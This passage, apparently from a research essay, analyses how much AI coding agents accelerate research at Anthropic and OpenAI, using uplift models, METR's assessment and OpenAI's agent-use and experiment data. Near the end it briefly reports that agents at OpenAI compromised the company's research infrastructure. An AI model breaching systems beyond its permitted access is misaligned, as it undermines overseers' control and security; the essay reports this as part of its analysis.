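and the bracket is zero when M = e², about 7.4. Anthropic's 8 happens to lie close to that, which Kwa calls a "fun mathematical coincidence". It would not survive much more growth. If code per person reached 28 times the old level, as on the fitted exponential, U would be 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 5.3 at σ = 1.

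The choice of β currently matters much more than the choice of σ. Kwa uses 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked, and accepts that a fuller analysis should vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas the uplift is 8^β, which is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. The uplift is below 2 if they spent less than a third of their time coding. Anthropic could presumably estimate β more precisely from its own records of the years before coding agents.

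### Which ceilings the figure rules out

Under a strict bottleneck (σ = 0), code output can rise only as far as the other work does. Even if coding were instant, both could rise to at most 1/(1 − β) times their old level, which is 2 here. Anthropic's code output per person passed that level in late 2025. The strict bottleneck fits the eightfold rise only if coding used to fill at least 87.5% of the working day, or if six of every eight lines merged today are padding or serve no purpose.

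Code output can rise without limit at any σ above zero, so low positive values can be ruled out only as implausible. At σ = 0.1, researchers would have to code about a million times as fast. At σ = 0.3, they would code 114 times as fast and spend 17 minutes of an eight-hour day coding. Kwa thinks the real speed-up is below 23-fold and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, or about 80 minutes a day. Each condition implies that σ is at least about 0.5.

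That bound is still compatible with saturation. At σ = 0.5, total uplift can never exceed 4, and Anthropic's researchers would already be at 2.75. Even instant coding would raise their output by only another 45%. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 10, and their output could still grow 3.6-fold. The eightfold rise is therefore good evidence against a ceiling of 2, but not against one of 4 or 10. Because of the coincidence that makes the present uplift easy to estimate, that estimate is little help in predicting how much further uplift can go.

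Records of how researchers spend their time would help estimate the ceiling. If they now spend 10% of their day coding, an eightfold rise in code implies a σ of 0.40 and a ceiling of 3.2. At 30% the ceiling is 8.3, and at 40% it is 51. These records would first need a definition of coding. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months, and engineers there mostly direct Claude and review its work. If only typing counts, the share could be well under 17%, but β would then also have to exclude the time people used to spend reading and reviewing code.

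These ceilings assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, each ceiling would rise by 30%, and Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate would go from 2.83 to 3.22. There is some sign that AI is also speeding up code review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is useful but far from enough to replace human reviewers.

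### How much of the eightfold rise is real

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value for this effect, based on the line counts in METR's early-2025 trial. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to a 4.4-fold rise. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the correction could be too large or too small.

The timing is some evidence that wordiness is not the main cause. AI was already writing most of the code when code per person reached 2.5 times its old level. The later models do not seem much wordier than the earlier ones, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 should mostly be additional code. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the total more than about twofold, but adds that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

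Some of the new code does things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Researchers with better things to do would still not spend an hour on worthless tasks, however much AI sped them up. METR staff mostly get less than a 25-fold speed-up on this kind of work. If they choose sensibly, then per hour the work would take by hand, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as the core code they would otherwise write.

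Other additions are more valuable but just as hard to assess. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The company almost certainly would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth less than four years of labour, perhaps far less.

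People may also code more than is good for their research because they enjoy it. This is a harder problem than wordiness because the method uses how people spend their time to judge what is valuable, and Kwa expects the distortion to grow as the tools improve. Someone who believes that other work is a strict bottleneck could argue that the eightfold rise shows people at Anthropic write too much code. The study of GitHub developers gives this argument some support, since interactive agents raised lines of code 8.4-fold but software releases by only 20%. The study's average gives hobbyists the same weight as professionals, and Anthropic's figure includes only merged code, but the study still shows that a rise of this size can come with a much smaller gain in finished work.

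The speed-up may also be concentrated on code that matters less. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that cannot easily replace each other. The speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines means they write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes code took up 90% of their old coding time and 2.66 if it took up 30%. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers the range to 1.84–2.08.

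In a more extreme version, AI would enormously speed up a small amount of low-stakes code and nothing else. Kwa finds this implausible because hardly anyone writes code by hand any more, which suggests that AI saves at least some time on the important parts. The model with two kinds of code can't be used to test for ceilings, because it combines code with other work by a Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out the other work ever becoming a hard limit.

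Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give researchers at Anthropic an uplift of more than 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks the analysis relies too heavily on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about who counts as a contributor, since code written for Anthropic's products doesn't necessarily speed up its research.

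Discounts like these lower both the uplift and the bound on σ. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller rises in useful code, again assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now spend at least 17% on it. It gives the uplift as a range, from its value at σ = 1 to its value at the lowest σ that fits.

| Real rise in useful code | Researcher uplift | Lowest σ | Ceiling at that σ |
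|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (no discount) | 2.8 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 4.4-fold (wordier code) | 2.1–2.3 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| 2.5-fold (Rush's discount) | 1.6–1.9 | 0.21 | 2.4 |

With Rush's discount, the data no longer rule out a ceiling only slightly above that of a strict bottleneck, and researchers could already be at almost 80% of that ceiling. So the case against a low ceiling depends on how strong the evidence is that most of the new code is worth having. Asking engineers or a model to grade a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 would help more than further quarters of line counts.

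### A fourfold gain beside progress that has not doubled

Anthropic's staff put the gain higher than Kwa does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a survey in which technical staff compared their productivity with the model and without any AI. The gains they reported varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic later added that it had polled 130 people from its research teams in March, and that the median respondent reported about four times the output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

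The same system card puts the effect on the overall pace of AI progress at less than 2x. Anthropic explains the gap mainly by compute, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them, and faster coding does not provide the chips. It estimates that AI could double the pace in this way only if the productivity gain were roughly ten times larger. In June Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. (Kwa attributes that wording to the April document.)

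A fourfold gain per person and a pace that has not doubled can both be true because they measure different things, but the fourfold figure has weaker support. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, that relied on a staff survey about the previous model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and because people are known to judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A poll of 130 people addresses the small sample but not the poor judgment.

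Anthropic's checks of specific claims support the same conclusion. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but was smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

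Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research critique of the April survey, also doubts the fourfold figure if it is meant as a serial labour acceleration. Greenblatt believes that well-informed people at Anthropic would put that acceleration nearer 1.5 than 4. If it were 4, Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Greenblatt argues that, with so much at stake, Anthropic should have published the survey question, how long people spent answering it, and the company's own view of the result. An outside group could also interview employees who understand the different meanings of uplift.

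Greenblatt also rejects one of Anthropic's arguments for why Mythos Preview was not a concern. Anthropic said that any acceleration visible in the model's abilities must have come from the weaker models that helped build it, and so was no reason to worry about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks this inference is backwards, because if weaker models already speed up research, a stronger one should do so even more.

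### From faster researchers to faster progress

The larger disagreement is over how much faster research goes when researchers do. Greenblatt suggests

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the serial labour acceleration and both inputs are multiples of their starting levels. The exponents add up to 1, so if everyone works twice as fast and has twice the compute for experiments, research goes twice as fast. With compute unchanged, the second factor is 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times the pace. By this formula research doubles in pace at an uplift of about 3.5, which under Cobb-Douglas would take coding about 12 times as fast as before AI. Kwa thought in July that Anthropic could get there within a year or so.

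That calculation covers only research. In Greenblatt's full estimate, a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The table applies both steps to the estimates of uplift discussed so far.

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess, April | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
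| Kwa, with wordier and low-stakes code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Kwa, Cobb-Douglas | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Even if the staff survey is exactly right, all of these estimates put the pace of AI progress at less than double. This result depends partly on the exponents, which are guesses. Greenblatt considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, that range multiplies the pace of research by between 1.37 and 2.07, a wider spread than any reasonable change in σ produces in Kwa's analysis.

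Greenblatt estimates that doubling AI progress would take an uplift of about 5.3, and reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around 8. Anthropic's "ten times larger" implies about 40. If Anthropic is assuming a power law, its exponent for labour is only about 0.19, and the present fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt suggests that the company publish the model behind its estimate, unless it meant only that a loosely worded survey would have to produce an answer of 40.

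Anthropic's estimate also fits a model with a ceiling. An Amdahl curve that reaches 2 at an uplift of 40 gives 1.6 for an uplift of 4 and never rises above 2.05. Both this curve and the power law agree with everything Anthropic said in April, but if staff became 400 times as productive, progress would be about three times as fast under the power law and only about twice as fast under the Amdahl curve. Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it has no ceiling. However, Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold and acknowledges that inputs might substitute less easily beyond that.

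The slow response to labour offers only limited reassurance, because compute is growing too. Kwa puts that growth at threefold a year, which by the same formula makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold counts only AI's contribution, which would have just doubled the pace of research.

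## The pace of model improvement at Anthropic

All of these estimates of the pace of AI progress are based on researchers' output. In autumn 2026, METR measured the pace more directly, using the test scores of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

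According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

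METR published the assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR could name what it had seen but not describe it. Its list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might still disagree even if they could read all of it.

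METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

### How the index works

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both versions use item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In a common form of the theory, a model with capability θ solves a question of difficulty d with probability

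1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a sets how sharply success depends on capability. Analysts choose the values that best reproduce all the known results, and a model need not have taken every test. Each benchmark follows a logistic and flattens near a perfect score, but the index can keep rising as long as some benchmarks are still hard for the best models. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

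In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

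In an invented example, Anthropic's best model first solves half of benchmark A in October 2024, half of B a year later, and half of C a year after that. The pace has not changed if C is as far above B in difficulty as B is above A, but it has doubled if C is twice as far above B. To estimate the distance from B to C, analysts need models that solve part of both, and few models are strong enough. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread of difficulty.

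When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise corrects for that, and 1.4 is probably more accurate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores would exaggerate their progress and Anthropic's series would be the better guide. New tests that no developer had seen would help decide between these explanations, because models tuned to the old benchmarks should do worse on them.

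### A faster trend or a single jump

With only a year of scores, one unusually good model can look like a faster trend. Anthropic's earlier trend line, drawn through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

If progress then returned to its old pace and models arrived at an even rate, a straight line through the scores since October 2025 would show about 1.85 times the old pace after nine months and about 1.6 times after twelve. One jump could therefore produce much of the measured acceleration, but the estimate should fall as newer models arrive. Mowshowitz reports that it instead rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. This favours a lasting change only modestly, because both figures are well inside the margin of error.

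METR's own time horizons are weaker evidence of a recent acceleration. They were already doubling about every 3.6 months from 2024, the same rate as in METR's November figures. Those measurements cover public models from all developers, so they are more comparable with the 1.4 than with the 1.9. If the November figure is an average over several years, a recent change might also not show up in it.

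The index has other weaknesses that could bias it in either direction. If Anthropic has trained its recent models more heavily on tasks like those in its benchmarks, the scores will have risen faster than general ability. But METR warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index may miss improvements in models that already get nearly everything right.

Nearly all of the tests have clear answers, and METR calls their link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A model can get much better at running experiments without getting better at choosing which ones to run. The 1.9 figure therefore measures progress on checkable work, and the pace of progress in research judgment could be quite different.

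### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. More compute makes models better, but compute growing at a steady rate should produce a steady rate of progress. Compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth rate had risen, and METR could check this against the company's records of training compute.

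This does not rule out a change in how Anthropic divides its chips. METR had planned to examine the split between capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Moving chips from safety to capabilities research could make the index rise faster even if total compute grew no faster.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as estimated, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution.

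METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The public findings do not identify all of these factors, but a new training method could be one. Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Such a method can speed up progress for a while even if AI does no more of the research than before.

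### Twelve times faster work, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff believe AI has sped up their own work far more than it has sped up the company's progress. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji reactions, their average estimate was that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives earlier staff estimates of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4x for Mythos Preview.

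If the polls and the index are both right, the elasticity of progress with respect to staff uplift is

ln(1.9) / ln(12) ≈ 0.26

Each doubling of staff uplift would then make progress about 20% faster. But a model that Anthropic tested in October came partly from research done months earlier, when staff had weaker AI. Using the spring estimate of 4x instead raises the elasticity to 0.46. The table shows how much the elasticity depends on these choices.

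| Pace of progress | With staff uplift of 12x | With staff uplift of 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 1.72 (AI's share of it) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.14 | 0.24 |

All of these figures are well below 1, so returns diminish, but a single elasticity cannot show whether there is a ceiling. At an uplift of 12x, the power law fitted to Anthropic's April estimate predicts a pace of 1.6. The Amdahl curve fitted to the same estimate predicts 1.9, close to the curve's ceiling of 2.05. Greenblatt's formula, which has no ceiling, predicts 2.95. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes all three predictions.

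Cotra instead works back from the measured pace to the uplift it requires. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must then be four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the uplift needed by now at perhaps tenfold, and finds that this matches the polls surprisingly well. However, the calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes there is no ceiling, so the match is not evidence against one. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of only about 4.7x is enough to give a pace of 1.9, which would mean that staff overestimate their own gain by a factor of more than two.

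### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns over the coming year

METR looked for anything that would stop progress from accelerating further and found no clear bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this finding applies to the next year. The finding is the most important part of the assessment for choosing between a ceiling and continued growth, but it is also the part outsiders can check least. They know that METR saw metrics from the main stages of training, the amount of training compute in each domain, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, but not which possible bottlenecks METR examined in detail or how close it thought any of them was.

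The public index cannot show whether AI's uplift has reached a ceiling. With a ceiling, the index would keep rising at a constant, faster pace, which would appear on a chart as a steeper straight line. If uplift kept growing and nothing offset it, the line would bend upwards. METR's public estimate gives a single slope for the whole period since October 2025, and either case could produce that slope.

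With an elasticity of 0.26, the staff's estimated uplifts of 2x, 4x and 12x would give paces of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9, so progress should have been much faster in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year. If the pace was about 1.9 throughout, something besides these uplifts must have made up the difference in the early months. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025, but a steady pace would also fit an AI contribution that rose quickly and then levelled off.

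However, the index could rise in a straight line even while uplift was still growing. If the easy ideas run out sooner, as Cotra argues, researchers need more and more help from AI to keep the new pace. Uplift could then go from 4x to 12x without the line getting steeper, and the limit would come from the difficulty of the remaining problems.

Some of the interview evidence is public. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and that AI now lets them try many more. Those experiments had been limited by researchers' time, not chips. This is evidence against a strict compute bottleneck in the past, but it also suggests how one could develop. A lab with spare chips can speed up until it has filled them with useful experiments. After that, faster coding helps only if researchers choose better experiments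 or make each one use less compute. A year of rapid progress while the chips were filling up would have given little sign of this limit.

*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that the bottleneck will move to hardware and verification. Engineers can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but testing the idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data. This objection helps explain why a reported 12x uplift comes with only 1.9x progress. It is a weaker argument against the measured pace, because the AECI measures finished models and so already reflects any time researchers spent waiting for chips.

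People are another possible bottleneck. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If people must still do those parts at their old speed, Amdahl's law caps the overall gain from speeding up everything else. But researchers also described early "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. If they do, the ceiling would rise, and today's reliance on people would be a poor guide to 2027.

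The weight given to METR's finding should therefore depend on how much one trusts its judgment. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of those conclusions matched his own, though he also found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. However, the METR team was not unanimous about the pace, and forecasting bottlenecks accurately is harder than measuring past scores.

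Anthropic could make the finding easier to check without publishing its methods. Separate AECI slopes for each half of the year would show whether the pace of improvement was changing. Figures for how long experiments waited for chips in 2025 and in 2026 would show whether a fixed supply of chips was limiting faster researchers.

### Anthropic's August risk report and its own threshold

Three months earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate.

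The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This complaint is reasonable, because all these estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

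According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had previously found that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

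In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

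It is debatable whether the measured pace alone meets the threshold, which compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's baseline may include an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic, and the ratio would be below 1.9 against a faster baseline. Anthropic avoided having to settle the question by relying partly on future models, but its claim then depends on no bottleneck holding those models back.

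## Agent spending, code and experiments inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has, including how much its staff use AI agents, how often the agents succeed, how much code the staff produce, and how many experiments they run. It published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a second piece with the same title on 18 November. If the company were near a ceiling, some later stage of its research should stay flat while the earlier stages kept growing.

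### From spending to experiments

Before June, people in OpenAI's research organisation worked more than agents did. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That was an elevenfold rise from about half a workday, a baseline that must date from before June.

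Spending rose even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz. Willison (2026) gives about $50 for April and $150 for June, based on OpenAI's chart. The figure passed $600 in August and reached $2,400 in October, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. The rise from $14 to $2,400 fits the recent growth rate that Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

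Later stages grew less than earlier ones. In the forum posts *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets OpenAI's November charts as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. The last column of the table gives each stage's pass-through elasticity relative to the stage above it.

| Stage | Growth from spring to October | Pass-through elasticity |
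|---|---|---|
| Daily AI spending, median researcher | about 170-fold | |
| Agent running time per researcher | 11-fold | 0.47 |
| Lines of code per contributor | about 8-fold | 0.87 |
| Experiments per researcher | small | below 0.2 if they rose by less than half |

The starting dates match only roughly. If the eightfold rise in code began before the spring, the elasticity of 0.87 is too high.

Spending and running time both measure AI labour, so the drop from 170-fold to 11-fold doesn't mean that most of the money was wasted. Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with an average. In mid-August a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over ten times the median, so much of the median's later growth probably came from ordinary researchers catching up with heavy users. By October more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four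 agents running at once. Newer models may also use more tokens per hour or cost more per token. Willison guesses that access to a new model caused the summer jump in spending.

Spending cannot double every month for long. After another year at that rate, the median researcher would use about $10 million of AI a day. When spending growth slows, code growth will probably slow too, even if the returns to each agent have not changed.

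### Whether experiments have reached a ceiling

The number of experiments is the only measure in the table that looks like it might be near a ceiling. It was still rising in August, when the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown considerably, so agents were not the only possible cause. By Grendel1209's reading, agent use has grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments has hardly changed.

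A shortage of chips would explain why the number of experiments per researcher stayed flat. If every chip is busy, each researcher can run more experiments only if the company adds chips faster than staff or makes its experiments smaller. The number would also stay flat if researchers were using agents to run larger experiments instead of more of them.

Agents also save researchers time without increasing the number of experiments, for example by fixing broken runs. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI could publish how many chip-hours a typical experiment uses and how long it waits to start.

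Staff value agents at far less than eightfold. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents are equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1.67. The serial labour acceleration would be lower still. Respondents may dislike the idea of losing colleagues, so the true value could be higher.

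### What the success rates measure

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

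These averages depend on what researchers delegate as well as on how good the agents are. Suppose that researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and that agents were as good at each in March as in October. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 39% in October, the average success rate would have risen from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers did use agents more for monitoring as the year went on, so some of the measured gain may come from this shift.

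The bias can also go the other way, because people delegate harder work as agents improve. In a separate analysis of its coding agent Codex, OpenAI found that the share of users requesting work that would take a person more than eight hours grew fastest between December 2025 and May 2026, though from a low base. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers kept handing over harder work until agents failed half the time, the success rate would stay near 50% and look like a ceiling on a chart, even as agents improved and took over more of the research.

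Supervision also affects the rate. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher may correct a single agent early but leave four agents to finish on their own, so some tasks could count as unaided only because nobody was watching. For that report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include many of the open-ended ones that matter most in research.

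The two ranges of task length allow a rough estimate of the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own work. If success falls logistically with the logarithm of task length, the length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's tests, and the October figure is far below the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. By the same calculation, the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

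*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also finds slow growth in the 80% horizon, and argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap between benchmark results and performance in real research is large enough to support that argument, but the slow growth is weaker evidence, because an 80% standard is hard to meet when some tasks are impossible. If 15% of requests are too vague or depend on an idea that doesn't work, agents must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks, and it grew 2.6-fold in seven months.

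### From experiments to better models

More experiments may not produce proportionally more discoveries. Researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments test weaker ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a lab's best 100 ideas work. Its experiments detect 80% of the ideas that work but also give a false positive for 5% of those that don't. The lab finds 8 real improvements and 4 or 5 false ones. Agents then let it test another 200 ideas, of which only 4 work. After three times as many experiments, the lab has about 11 real improvements, 40% more than before, and about 14 false ones. More than half of its apparent improvements are now false, and it needs further tests to identify them.

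Checking can already lag behind what AI produces. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects AI research to need similar checking as agents propose more improvements.

Better ideas would help more than extra experiments, but agents at OpenAI have done little to choose which experiments to run. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output in August. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. If agents do become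 good at choosing experiments, the same number of experiments could produce more discoveries.

OpenAI's internal capabilities index comes closer to measuring the pace of AI progress. It has no row in the table because its zero point is arbitrary, which makes it meaningless to say that a score has doubled. The relevant question is whether the number of points OpenAI's models gain each month rises as agents do more of the work. A steep rise alone would not show that agents were responsible, since a new training method could also cause one. Epoch AI found that its public index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such training.

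The index also lags. METR (2026) pointed out in July that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only once a model has those capabilities. Most of the effect of the tenfold growth in agent use since July should therefore appear in models that OpenAI has not yet finished.

Grendel1209 sees the November report as evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so similar tools should have produced a similar acceleration. But METR measured models' test scores, which can improve faster even if the number of experiments stays flat. Comparing the two companies' indexes over the same months would be a better test.

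### The August restrictions and the demand for chips

In August, security restrictions at OpenAI created a natural experiment on compute. On 20 July, the company had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. On 7 August, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to require more secure environments for that model.

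In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

The quick reallocation suggests that OpenAI was short of chips. If chips had been plentiful, other projects would already have had all they could use, and most of Astra's share would have sat idle. OpenAI reports that researchers similarly described finding other uses for the compute, and concludes that it remains valuable and flexible when new controls are introduced. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that a safety restriction on one model may mostly move the work elsewhere.

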